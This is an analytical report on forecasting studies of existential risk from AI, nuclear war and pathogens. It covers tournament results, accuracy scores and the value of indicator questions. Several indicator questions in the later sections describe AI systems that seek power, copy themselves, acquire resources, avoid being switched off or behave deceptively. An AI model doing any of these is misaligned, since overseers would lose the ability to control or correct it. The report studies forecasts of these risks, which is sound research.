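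A ratio of two medians can be far from the typical forecaster's own ratio. Suppose three people put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.5%, respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.5%, which gives a step probability of 25%. But the forecasters' own step probabilities are 90%, 0.5% and 5%, so their median is 5% and none is close to 25%. The medians for separate causes also need not sum to the median for all causes together. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from the five separate causes sum to 0.47%, about half of the 1% they gave when the organisers asked about all causes together.

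Even so, some of the differences in the step columns are too large to dismiss. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Anyone who used the lower rung, catastrophe, to rank the two extinction risks would get the order wrong according to the superforecasters' own forecasts. Participants' reasons fit this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that they expected a war between great powers to hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern and to leave people alive in the Arctic or on remote Pacific islands. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI ranked as the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

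The ladder also helps show where the two groups disagree. On AI, experts gave nearly six times the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe, but the implied steps from catastrophe to extinction (25% and 18%) are fairly close. So the groups seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. On engineered pathogens, they differ by a factor of about four on catastrophe and a hundred on extinction, so most of the disagreement is about the step, although this conclusion rests on only seven experts.

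The nuclear questions had a third rung, the use of a weapon that kills more than 1,000 people in a single event. Superforecasters put this at 4% by 2030 and nuclear experts at 4.5%, though only 37 superforecasters and four nuclear experts answered. For a nuclear catastrophe by the same date the medians were 0.5% and 1%, and for extinction 0.001% and 0.02%. The experts' figure was about the same as the superforecasters' on the lowest rung, twice as high for catastrophe and 20 times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. A nuclear explosion that killed more than 1,000 people would resolve the question on which the groups already roughly agree, but not any disagreement about nuclear winter.

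Even on the lower rungs, forecasters couldn't rely on historical records alone. One question in the main tournament asked whether a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The teams usually put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, and several extrapolated this to a probability of 20% to 24% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 3.63% and the median biorisk expert 8.14%. They had reasons to go lower, including antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance, but they had to judge how much lower.

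### The ladder in time

Since a catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2100, the deadlines form a second series of nested questions. These are the medians for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Implied step | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
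| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Implied step | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The step probability rises with the deadline in both groups. Perhaps forecasters expected that early AI systems could do great damage but not kill everyone, and that later systems could do both. Timing may also explain part of the rise, because a catastrophe that begins in 2029 might not end in extinction until after 2030. In either case, an observed AI catastrophe in the 2020s would be a poor guide to the step probability of one in the 2080s.

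These forecasters would also learn very little from a few years without a catastrophe. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, someone whose probabilities equal the superforecasters' medians should lower her forecast for 2100 from 2.13% to 2.12%, since she expects almost all the risk to come later. The expert medians imply a fall from 12% to 11.7%. For nuclear catastrophe, the superforecasters' medians imply a larger fall, from 4% to 3.5%, because superforecasters spread that risk more evenly over the century.

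A survey after the tournament tried an indicator instead. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparably profound effect, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% on this assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without it. For AI experts, the figures were 6% and 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts. But read literally, the survey question covered extinction from any cause, not just AI, and the tournament medians for that were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The effect of assuming AGI could therefore be anything from a quadrupling to almost nothing.

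### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published its assessment in September 2025, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Errors in a hydrogen price and a test score come in different units, so the summary reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how far an accuracy score lies from the typical participant's relative to the usual spread.

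Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size separates a forecaster in the middle of the field from one who beats 57% of it. Educated members of the public, surveyed separately, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile.

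Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three questions were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

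| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but on average they still gave the actual outcome only about a one-in-four chance. On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so the two groups could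 get similar overall scores despite this difference.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

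### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

Superforecasters' better records are a weak reason to trust their 0.38% over the experts' 3%. Those records came from other questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics over a year or two, and the superforecasters had no clear advantage on the tournament's own short-run questions. The results don't support the experts' higher estimate either. The experts were less surprised by AI progress, but participants who were more accurate overall didn't tend to share their long-run fears.

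The result was different when skill was measured by reciprocal scores. Participants with high scores gave lower forecasts of extinction, including extinction from AI. The five AI experts in the top fifth of reciprocal scores had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Atanasov (2023) classes reciprocal scores as an intersubjective measure, one of five kinds of known signs of forecasting ability, alongside accuracy, behaviour, disposition and expertise. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-run accuracy, and if they also reflected long-run skill, the lower forecasts would deserve more weight. However, superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. The two groups were about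 equally good at predicting experts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The researchers favor a psychological explanation, in which people look for evidence that confirms their views and do so more freely as "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback" recede. This explanation also fits the groups' failure to converge after four months of debate.

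The same pattern would appear if the worried participants were reasoning well. Someone who thinks the danger comes from systems much more capable than those of the 2020s should expect a fairly ordinary few years followed by a serious risk, so her forecasts would look extreme only at long range. The pattern would be suspicious only if she expected visible trouble soon and had avoided forecasting it. The worried participants' overestimate of other people's fears is harder to explain this way, although people of all opinions tend to imagine that others agree with them.

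Participants who gave high probabilities to catastrophe from AI tended to do the same for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Perhaps some people take warnings about unprecedented events more seriously in general, or use larger numbers when they are unsure. If so, part of the disagreement about AI comes from these general differences between forecasters, and no benchmark result could resolve that part.

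### What a correlation near zero can rule out

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. If the worried and the unworried make similar short-run forecasts, they will get similar scores whatever happens, so short-run accuracy can't show which of them is right about 2100. The institute later ran a project to address this problem, in which sceptics and worried forecasters looked for questions on which their forecasts would differ.

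The two groups disagreed slightly, but on many questions this hardly affected their scores. The median superforecaster gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2024, and the median nuclear expert gave 2%. No such event occurred, so their Brier scores would be 0.000225 and 0.0004. If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the group figures of 2.3% and 8.6% would give Brier scores of 0.955 and 0.835, a gap about 680 times as large as the one on the nuclear question. A forecaster's overall rank can therefore depend mainly on a few surprises, and the four AI surprises were hardly independent, because all four came from unexpectedly fast progress in the same kind of system.

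Luck of this sort weakens any correlation that does exist. If accuracy scores are partly skill and partly luck, then, roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill).

The near-zero results are evidence against a strong relation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. If the true correlation between skill and low forecasts of extinction is 0.3, and skill accounts for 30% of the variation in accuracy scores, the expected correlation in the data is 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss this one roughly four times in ten. Among 30 AI experts, the threshold would be 0.36.

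The participants were also a select group, which makes correlations harder to find. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. A relation does appear when the public is included. The public's forecasts were much less accurate, and their median probability of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 2%, compared with 0.074% for superforecasters and 0.55% for nuclear experts. But these groups differ in many ways, and the public's answers about extinction also changed greatly with the format of the question.

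Another problem with the short-run questions is that someone who assumed trends would continue could match or beat most individual participants. That assumption is useful for forecasting the price of hydrogen two years ahead, but people who argue over AI disagree about whether it also works for the rest of the century, so a good score on these questions can't settle their argument.

### Later work and the 2030 questions

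The institute has since set up panels that repeatedly ask experts about AI. In a comment published as *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, its chief executive writes that superforecasters and experts have so far been relatively aligned on how AI affects biological and cybersecurity risks. Similarly, in the nuclear forecasts, the two groups agreed about a single explosion but disagreed about extinction. Their agreement on nearer and smaller dangers hasn't shown that either group is right about extinction.

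The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. It covers global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, labour force participation in rich countries, American spending on computer research, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups expected to be about two. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. It plans to repeat the comparison in 2050.

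Most of these outcomes will separate the groups only slightly, but whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written extensively about advanced AI, affirms by 2030 that AGI exists could separate them more. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median expert 9%, so the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one if he does and the superforecasters' by 99 to 91 if he doesn't. Either result would be evidence about when AGI arrives, and most participants in both groups expected it by 2100 anyway.

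## Ranking AI indicator questions by how much they would change a forecast

The short-run questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament revealed little about who was right on extinction, and nobody had measured beforehand how informative each question would be. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for better questions in its conditional trees study, by estimating how much a forecaster would learn from each event interviewees had suggested. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a probability for each and a new forecast of the final outcome at the end of every branch. The researchers did most of the work between May 2022 and October 2023 and published it in August 2024.

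### From interviews to questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the experts through recommendations from funders and contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, while the median AI expert in the earlier tournament had put it at 3%.

Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event by about 2030 that would raise this probability a lot, and then for further events by about 2050 and 2070. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of the most valuable questions came from their interview, but they still tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events.

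The institute's question writers then gave most of the 75 resulting questions precise criteria, which could change what a question was about. One interviewee worried that AI systems would lock many people out of an important part of life, for example through a blacklist, and that society would respond inadequately. The final question, on "administrative disempowerment", sets thresholds for harms such as frozen assets and lost votes but omits society's response. If an AI system kept 5% of citizens from voting and the government scrapped the system the next day, the answer would still be yes.

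Eight superforecasters first rated each question in about a minute, then spent around 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. Seven or eight of them ended up rating 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. All eight had already debated AI risk at length with worried experts in the project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven experts also rated questions, but only a few each. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

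### Measuring how informative a question is

The study measured a question's value of information as the amount by which a forecaster expects its answer to reduce her uncertainty about the target. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For someone who gives an event the probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at p = 50%, where it equals one bit, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. With U for extinction and c for the indicator event, the value of information is

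H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))].

The first term is the forecaster's current uncertainty, and the brackets contain her average uncertainty once she knows the indicator's answer. Knowing the answer to the target question itself would remove all her uncertainty, so dividing the value of information by H(P(U)) gives a percentage of the maximum value.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance of happening. Her extinction forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not.

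| | Probability of extinction | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.811 |
| If the event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 0.335 |
| If it does not (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.878 |

Her average entropy after the answer is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or 0.769 bits. The expected fall is 0.042 bits, about 5% of the maximum. The more likely answer would make her less certain, because 29.7% is closer to 50% than 25% is, but the large fall in entropy from the other answer outweighs this.

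Suppose the same forecaster considers a terrible event that has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening and would raise her forecast from 25% to 90%. The question of whether it will happen scores only 0.17% of the maximum, about a thirtieth of the reassuring event's score. The score is low because she is almost sure the answer will be no, and a no would lower her forecast only to 24.9%.

A question about an unlikely event can still score well if the forecaster thinks extinction is also very unlikely. One superforecaster put extinction from AI at 0.1% and gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the extinction forecast to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, half of the original 0.1% came from futures in which the event occurs. The question scores 25% of the maximum on these answers, because a yes would multiply the forecast by 100 and a no would halve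 it.

The percentage allows comparison between people with very different levels of worry. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.25% has only 0.025 bits of uncertainty to resolve, compared with 0.811 bits for someone at 25%. However, decision theory usually defines the value of information as the expected benefit of making a better decision. A question could score highly on this measure even if neither answer would lead anyone to act differently.

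### The ranking

The table shows some of the questions, ordered by the superforecasters' average score as a percentage of the maximum. The question on intelligence parity comes from Metaculus, and the others come from the interviews.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters' average probability | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, with an ineffectual response | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | – |
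| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens look feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading lab's AI system behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| High AI spending, hard alignment, little political attention | 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
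| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A machine matches human experts in a broad test | 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The answer to the top question is yes only if AI systems kill more than a million people within a year, without any human in control having intended it. A panel of experts must then find that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster over the next three years by less than 10%. The question is almost a rung on a severity ladder, since any extinction caused by AI would also kill more than a million people. That overlap may explain part of its high score.

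The revenue question is whether companies' revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, will at least double over every two-year period between 2023 and 2030, according to one of four named market research firms. That would mean at least an eightfold rise by 2029. The power-seeking question covers behaviour such as taking over a bank account, self-copying or hacking by systems that cost at least $5 million to develop.

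None of the ten platform questions scored above 0.28%. The highest-scoring one was whether OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (getting AI systems much more capable than people to do what people intend). A long-standing bet on whether a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2030 scored 0.27%, and a question about a language model beating a top chess player scored zero. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, they scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

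The platforms had never tried to collect informative indicators, and many people may answer a question about chess because it is fun. The comparison therefore shows that looking for informative questions works better than picking popular ones. The study didn't test whether a cheaper search, such as a prize for platform users who write the most informative questions, would work as well as hour-long expert interviews, so the interviews may not be necessary.

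The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the superforecaster who would have gone from 0.1% to 10%. That person's score of 25% accounts for most of the 3.55% average for administrative disempowerment, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. If the question had scored 0.5% overall, the ninefold advantage would have been closer to sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in the average because an unusual opinion in a small group may be common in a larger population. That is a fair reason to keep the answer, but second place in the ranking then depends largely on one person's answer.

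Differences in score between individual questions were not statistically significant within either group. When the researchers resampled the superforecasters' answers, the power-seeking question outscored the other later questions 87% of the time, and the question about mass deaths did so 67% of the time. The power-seeking question has a lower average score than the mass-deaths question but more consistent support, so it may be the better choice for someone who wants an indicator most forecasters will find useful.

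### Where experts and superforecasters differed

Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm. Experts saw some value in these too, but put much more weight on whether anyone will have learned to align advanced AI. Their top question was whether there will still be no aligned AGI by 2070. A system counts as aligned AGI here only if it passes difficult tests of knowledge and programming, does well on alignment tests, and convinces most leading safety researchers that it isn't pretending to be aligned.

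If no such system existed by 2070, experts would raise their forecasts of extinction to 1.5 times their original value on average, while superforecasters would lower theirs to 0.8 times. Superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI probably has no AGI at all, while experts may have imagined a world where AGI exists and nobody knows how to control it. Nobody could tell from the answer alone which of these worlds had come about.

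The questions that experts rated highest also take longest to resolve. Their ratings averaged 5.9% of the maximum for questions due between 2040 and 2070, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030, a significant difference (p = .043). For superforecasters, the averages were 1.5% and 1.2%. The most worried people, who would benefit most from an early indicator, therefore expected to learn little from the next few years.

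These results come from four to six experts per question. Every expert in the ratings was more worried than every superforecaster, so the study can't show whether the two groups' different preferences come from expertise or worry. McCaslin and colleagues also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

### What a high score means

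The value of information measures how much a forecaster expects her beliefs to change, and those beliefs may be wrong. Someone who thinks comets bring disasters would give a high score to the question of whether astronomers will discover a bright comet next year. If they do, she will become more worried, as she predicted, but the comet will have no effect on the risk. The superforecasters' scores have a better basis, but no one can check them against past extinctions.

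A reader asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment occurred as if it didn't, when such a warning could also prompt people to reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that this kind of harm might not provoke a useful response, or might be particularly hard to recover from. It also noted that a similar group of worried people expected the risk to fall after AI accidents that killed many people or did great damage. A category as broad as "AI warning shots" is therefore hard to use as an indicator, because the details of an incident could determine whether it should raise or lower the forecast.

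The scores were also unstable for the questions that will resolve soonest. For questions due by 2030, the correlation between the same superforecasters' scores in the one-minute and 20-minute rounds was only 0.03. Every respondent gave the revenue question a score of zero in the first round, but it ranked second among these questions in the next round. The person who gave administrative disempowerment 25% had given it 1.8% two months earlier, when the question was worded the same way.

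The longer round presumably produced better answers, and some questions changed between rounds, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the later scores are random. For the questions due in 2050 or later, the correlation was 0.99, mostly because the scores for mass deaths were very high and fairly stable. Correlations for most of the other later questions were between 0.1 and 0.4.

Averaging can also produce a pair of numbers that no single person could coherently hold. Superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment an average probability of 16%, and the event would multiply their risk forecasts by 13.4 on average. For one person, those numbers would mean that the event accounted for more than twice her total risk, since 0.16 × 13.4 is about 2.1. The averages mix people who gave the event a low probability and a large effect with people who did the reverse. A policymaker who combined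 the averages into one forecast would greatly overestimate how much a yes should raise it.

Scores for separate questions also can't simply be added, since one event may make another more likely. Seven superforecasters therefore gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, on mass deaths, administrative disempowerment, pathogens and power-seeking. If all four events happened, the group's forecast of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its starting level. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that level, though the forecasters would not have all four answers until 2050.

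By the time of this survey, in early 2024, the superforecasters' average forecast had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. Almost all of the rise came from two people, one of whom went from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. None of the four questions had come due, so something else changed their minds, perhaps recent events or the exercise itself. Both forecasts rose about fourfold in under a year, which is more than most of the indicators would have moved them.

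This complicates the proposed survey of the same people after 2030. Suppose a forecaster said she would double her estimate if a certain event happened. If the event happens and her estimate has doubled by the time of the survey, the event may have caused the change, or she may have changed her mind for other reasons. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking for new forecasts shortly before and shortly after each question resolves. A quicker test would use topics where results come sooner, and the Forecasting Research Institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games.

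### Where the questions stand

Few people have answered the questions that the institute posted to Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters in January 2025, who together gave it 7.9%. Manifold's version stood at 34% in December 2025. Its probability and trading volume were the same as in March, so apparently nobody had traded in between.

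The power-seeking question had higher probabilities. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* stood at 70% in October 2024, with 12 forecasters, and Manifold's counterpart stood at 66% in May 2025. If these numbers are about right, a yes would not be a strong warning, because a coherent forecaster who gives an event 70% can multiply her forecast of extinction by at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, when it happens. The criteria are also broad enough to include a developer's attempt to disable an expensive system that has hacked into something on its own, so people may already have reason to argue over whether the AI incidents of 2026 count as a yes.

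The platforms made the question about mass deaths conditional. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) had a forecast from 22 people that December of a 69% chance of a poor response if such a disaster happens. This cannot be compared with the 6% from superforecasters, which is the probability that both the disaster and the poor response happen.

In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gave these probabilities of extinction:

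| Indicator | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| AI system shut down for power-seeking by 2050 | 45% | 13% |

The figures are far higher than the superforecasters' and are hard to reconcile with each other. The overall probability of extinction has to lie between the two numbers in each row. That range is 5% to 13% in the revenue row and 13% to 45% in the power-seeking row. The two ranges can both hold only if the overall probability is 13%, the doubling of revenue is certain and the shutdown is impossible, but the shutdown had a 66% probability on another Manifold market. Traders in an active market could profit from correcting such a contradiction, but the total volume here was 230 units of play money, less than a quarter of the 1,000 that the site offered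 newcomers.

The same page still listed both outcomes of administrative disempowerment, so Manifold had evidently not resolved that question by May 2026. The revenue question could resolve no before 2030, because one two-year period without a doubling is enough. It can resolve yes only if growth continues until the end.

The deception question has a low bar. It will resolve yes if a leading lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if this caused no harm. Since AI companies publish results from their own safety tests, a laboratory finding could be enough for a yes. The experts gave this question a 66% chance of resolving yes, and neither group expected to learn much from the answer.

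The pathogen question was not among those posted to the platforms, and it can't resolve until someone chooses and convenes a panel of specialists. For the answer to be yes, at least 60% of the panel would have to agree by 2030 that someone could probably create, within the next 70 years, a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction. At least 30% would also have to agree that creating it would probably cost less than $5 million.

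## Whether near-term AI indicators divide sceptics from the concerned

Two people who disagree about extinction can both learn from an indicator and still disagree just as much, so settling their argument requires a question whose answer would bring their forecasts closer together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched for such questions with 22 people who held very different views on AI. The figures here come from the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Wharton's staff profile *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* also lists a 2025 version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

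### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Since the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the results apply more to these two groups than to superforecasters and experts in general.

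The target question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Including collapse makes the question even harder to score than one about extinction alone, because confirming that a collapse met the definition would take a million years.

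Participants debated on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and four that they spent about an hour on. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

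The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Much of this small convergence came from the news. Three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

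In a survey at the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group used. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining gap, although some participants complained that the other side had missed their point. Small changes of mind are also common when scholars work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had done so, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those researchers had run joint studies that showed when each side's theory held, but the AI forecasters had no such data.

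### The value of discrimination

The value of discrimination is how much, on average, the answer to an indicator question should reduce the disagreement between two people. The value of information is the equivalent measure for one person's uncertainty.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement with the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose Alice gives the catastrophe probability p and Bob gives it q. If Bob is right, Alice could expect a better score by switching to his forecast, and if Alice is right, Bob could expect a better score by switching to hers. Adding the two gains gives

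D(p, q) = (p − q) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))].

D is zero if they agree, and it grows with the gap between their probabilities and with the gap between their odds. The value of discrimination is then

D now − [w × D if the event happens + (1 − w) × D if it does not],

where w is a compromise between the probabilities that Alice and Bob give the event. (It comes from the geometric mean of their odds.) Dividing by D now gives the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove.

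In an almost perfect example from the report, Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and lower them to below 1% if it did not. They disagree only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

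The value of discrimination can also be negative, because two people who interpret an answer differently can expect to disagree more after learning it. A single person cannot coherently expect to become more uncertain by learning an answer.

### The best shared indicator

The strongest question was whether, by 31 December 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

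There were 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of them, this question was expected to remove more disagreement than any other question resolving by 2030, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The runner-up, about an AI system that writes and releases better AI software without permission, ranked first for only seven pairs.

The report works through the pair with the median result, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

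| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes from METR or a similar project | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Existential catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Existential catastrophe, after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Existential catastrophe, after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22.17%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. The 5.35% is the fall in D, from about 1.135 to 1.074, and the 21.48 seems to come from taking that percentage off 22.7. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points. Either way, the best indicator in the study would narrow the roughly 23-point gap by about one point.

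Even that point depends on whose probabilities we use. If Yael is right that the chance of a yes is 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because by her own probabilities her forecast should not move on average. If Blake is right that it is 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore comes from Blake's belief that Yael overestimates the chance of a yes and will have to lower her forecast.

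Pairs who disagreed more about the chance of a yes could expect their forecasts to converge more. Riley, a concerned participant, put that chance at 55%, while Flint, a sceptic, put it at 1%. A no, which Flint considered almost certain, would lower Riley's risk forecast from 30% to 24%. The question was expected to remove 23% of their disagreement.

### How each side would read the result

A yes would impress most sceptics, and the median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said they would respond to a demonstration. One sceptic, James, was less impressed, because a model might barely pass all three tests, might have no tendency to harm anyone, and would probably prompt people to work harder on safety.

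Some of the concerned group would become more worried after a yes, because it would mean that dangerous systems were arriving sooner. Others would become less worried, reasoning that evaluators had caught the problem in time or that governments would now act. Riley mentioned both effects and wasn't sure how they would balance out, but still gave a higher forecast. The group's median forecast after a yes was 25%, the same as its original median.

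The sceptics expected a no, so it would have little effect on them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured by several years of progress without these abilities, but its median after a no was still 22.78%. The two medians would therefore be more than 20 points apart whichever way the question resolves.

The concerned group's median probability of a yes was also different in the two versions of the question, at 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version, although the wording was almost the same. Another question asked about two AI incidents that kill large and increasing numbers of people. If this happened, the median concerned participant would have gone up to 37% after ten minutes' thought, but down to 17% after an hour's. Individual forecasts in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. If an extra 50 minutes can reverse the expected effect of a disaster, a one-point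 difference between Blake and Yael is too small to distinguish from noise.

### What newer evaluations can imply before 2030

The METR question could resolve yes at any time before the deadline, but no only after it. A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that the most advanced models have all three abilities. An evaluation showing that a model can complete long programming tasks or break into a computer would be relevant but not enough, because the model must also be able to acquire resources and stay running when people try to stop it. The AI incidents of 2026 may be evidence of some of these abilities, but they are not an evaluator's finding about all three.

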